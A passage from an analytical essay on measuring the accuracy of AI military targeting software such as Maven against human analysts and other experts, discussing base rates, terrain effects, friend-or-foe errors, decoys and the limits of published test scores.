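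The software may have done worse in Somalia, but both figures could also be true of the same system. Suppose 100 of 1,000 video clips contain a vehicle, and the software correctly classifies 80% of the clips with a vehicle and 80% of those without. It finds 80 vehicles and raises 180 false alarms, so its accuracy is 80%, but 69% of its detections are wrong.

Results also depend on the location. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that Maven's training images were mostly of deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that some models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. It also says some algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. These figures are also second-hand, but the pattern is plausible, and a single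 rate for Maven would not show it.

Maven has changed a lot since 2024 and probably no longer scores 60%. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes dramatic improvement but gives no accuracy figure. Its figures are for gains in speed and staffing. It reports, for example, that Maven helped American forces strike about ten times as many targets in a day as before, and that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In a 2026 interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, the host complained that the government will not say whether such systems work.

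Even if the 84% for analysts and 60% for software were exact, the army could find more tanks by using both than by relying on analysts alone, because analysts cannot look at every image. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. If a day's images contain 1,000 tanks and analysts have time for a tenth of the images, they find 84 tanks at a rate of 84%. Software that searches every image at 60% finds 600. If analysts then check each detection and recognise 84% of the real tanks, 504 remain, six times as many as the analysts found alone.

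The army would still need to know how many of the other detections were false and how many of those false ones the analysts accepted. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in rapid succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), and someone working at that pace is unlikely to be right 84% of the time.

### Telling friend from foe

Someone who recognises a tank in a picture may still be unable to tell whose it is, because both sides in a war may use the same model. Maven's map marks friendly forces and places such as schools and hospitals in blue, and those markings must depend partly on records of where they are. An outdated record, as at Minab, could cause an error there however good the image recognition is.

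Some people who worked on Maven believe that software would reduce friendly fire. One of them had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011 and told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". That may be true, but one case chosen because a person got it wrong cannot show whether people or software are better overall. The same software might have fired at friendly soldiers whom people recognised in other cases.

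A controlled comparison would show soldiers and software the same mixture of friendly forces, enemies and civilians, with the same radio reports and the same few seconds to decide. It would have to count the enemies they failed to shoot as well as the friendly soldiers they shot, because a soldier who never fires makes no friendly-fire mistakes. The scenes should also include a realistic share of friendly soldiers, because people who expect enemies may fire more readily.

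### Disguise and decoys

Snow and jungle make tanks harder to recognise, but only an enemy adapts to the software. A measured error rate is an average weighted by how often each kind of case appears. Because an enemy can choose the cases, the rate is much less useful in war than for identifying species in a forest.

Suppose software recognises 90% of tanks in the open and 20% of tanks under a certain kind of net. If one tank in ten has a net, the software recognises 83% overall. If the enemy learns of the weakness and puts nets on every tank, the rate drops to 20%, and the original test result, though accurate, no longer predicts how the software will perform. Human analysts can also be fooled, but they may notice that a tank has left no tracks, and they do not all make the same mistake, as copies of one program tend to do.

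Deception occurs in nature too, and Durso and colleagues mention snakes that mimic species from other families. But mimicry evolves over many generations, so a snake expert's error rate this year is a fair guide to next year's.

Concealment also works differently against people and software. During one American raid, according to Kraus, Maven detected someone in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A net that hides a tank from an analyst may not hide it from a program that also uses infrared, and a pattern that causes the program to make errors may look obviously strange to a person.

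Decoys also make it unclear what counts as a correct answer. In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, software found a tank in satellite images, a person approved it as a target, and the software signalled a rocket launcher to strike it. Accounts differ on whether the tank was inflatable or just out of service. If it was inflatable, an evaluator could mark the software and the person right for finding the exercise's target or wrong for mistaking a decoy for a working tank, depending on what the task was.

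A more useful test would give a separate team a few weeks to fool the analysts and the software with nets, paint and decoys. The evaluator would report how often each trick fooled the analysts and how often it fooled the software, and would repeat the test when the software changed. The results would show whether the software fails on simple tricks that a person would see through. They would not give an error rate for the next war, since a real enemy may be cleverer or have more time.

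### What the scores can support

The tests of people have the same weaknesses. Their samples are narrow. One test used seven bumblebee experts and 20 pairs of pictures, and another covered a single army corps. The snake experts came from online groups, and those who took part may differ from those who ignored the invitation.

The tests also withheld context that experts normally use, which probably lowered their scores. Other conditions probably raised the scores, since the bumblebee experts had unlimited time and the snake test did not involve patients waiting for treatment. It is hard to tell which effect was larger, so the scores cannot be treated as either a lower or an upper limit on how well experts perform in practice.

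Some of the answer keys were also doubtful. The ratsnake labels were based on photographs, but telling these snakes apart may require DNA. The published summary of the Maven comparison does not explain its answer key.

These problems affect comparisons on identical pictures less than they affect the scores themselves. The snake test is reasonable evidence that the 2019 software and online volunteers were about equally good at identifying the snakes in those 248 photographs. But the experts' error rate of one third mostly reflects how difficult the researchers made the photographs, so it is poor evidence of how often snake experts are wrong in general and a poor basis for the error rate a regulator allows a machine.
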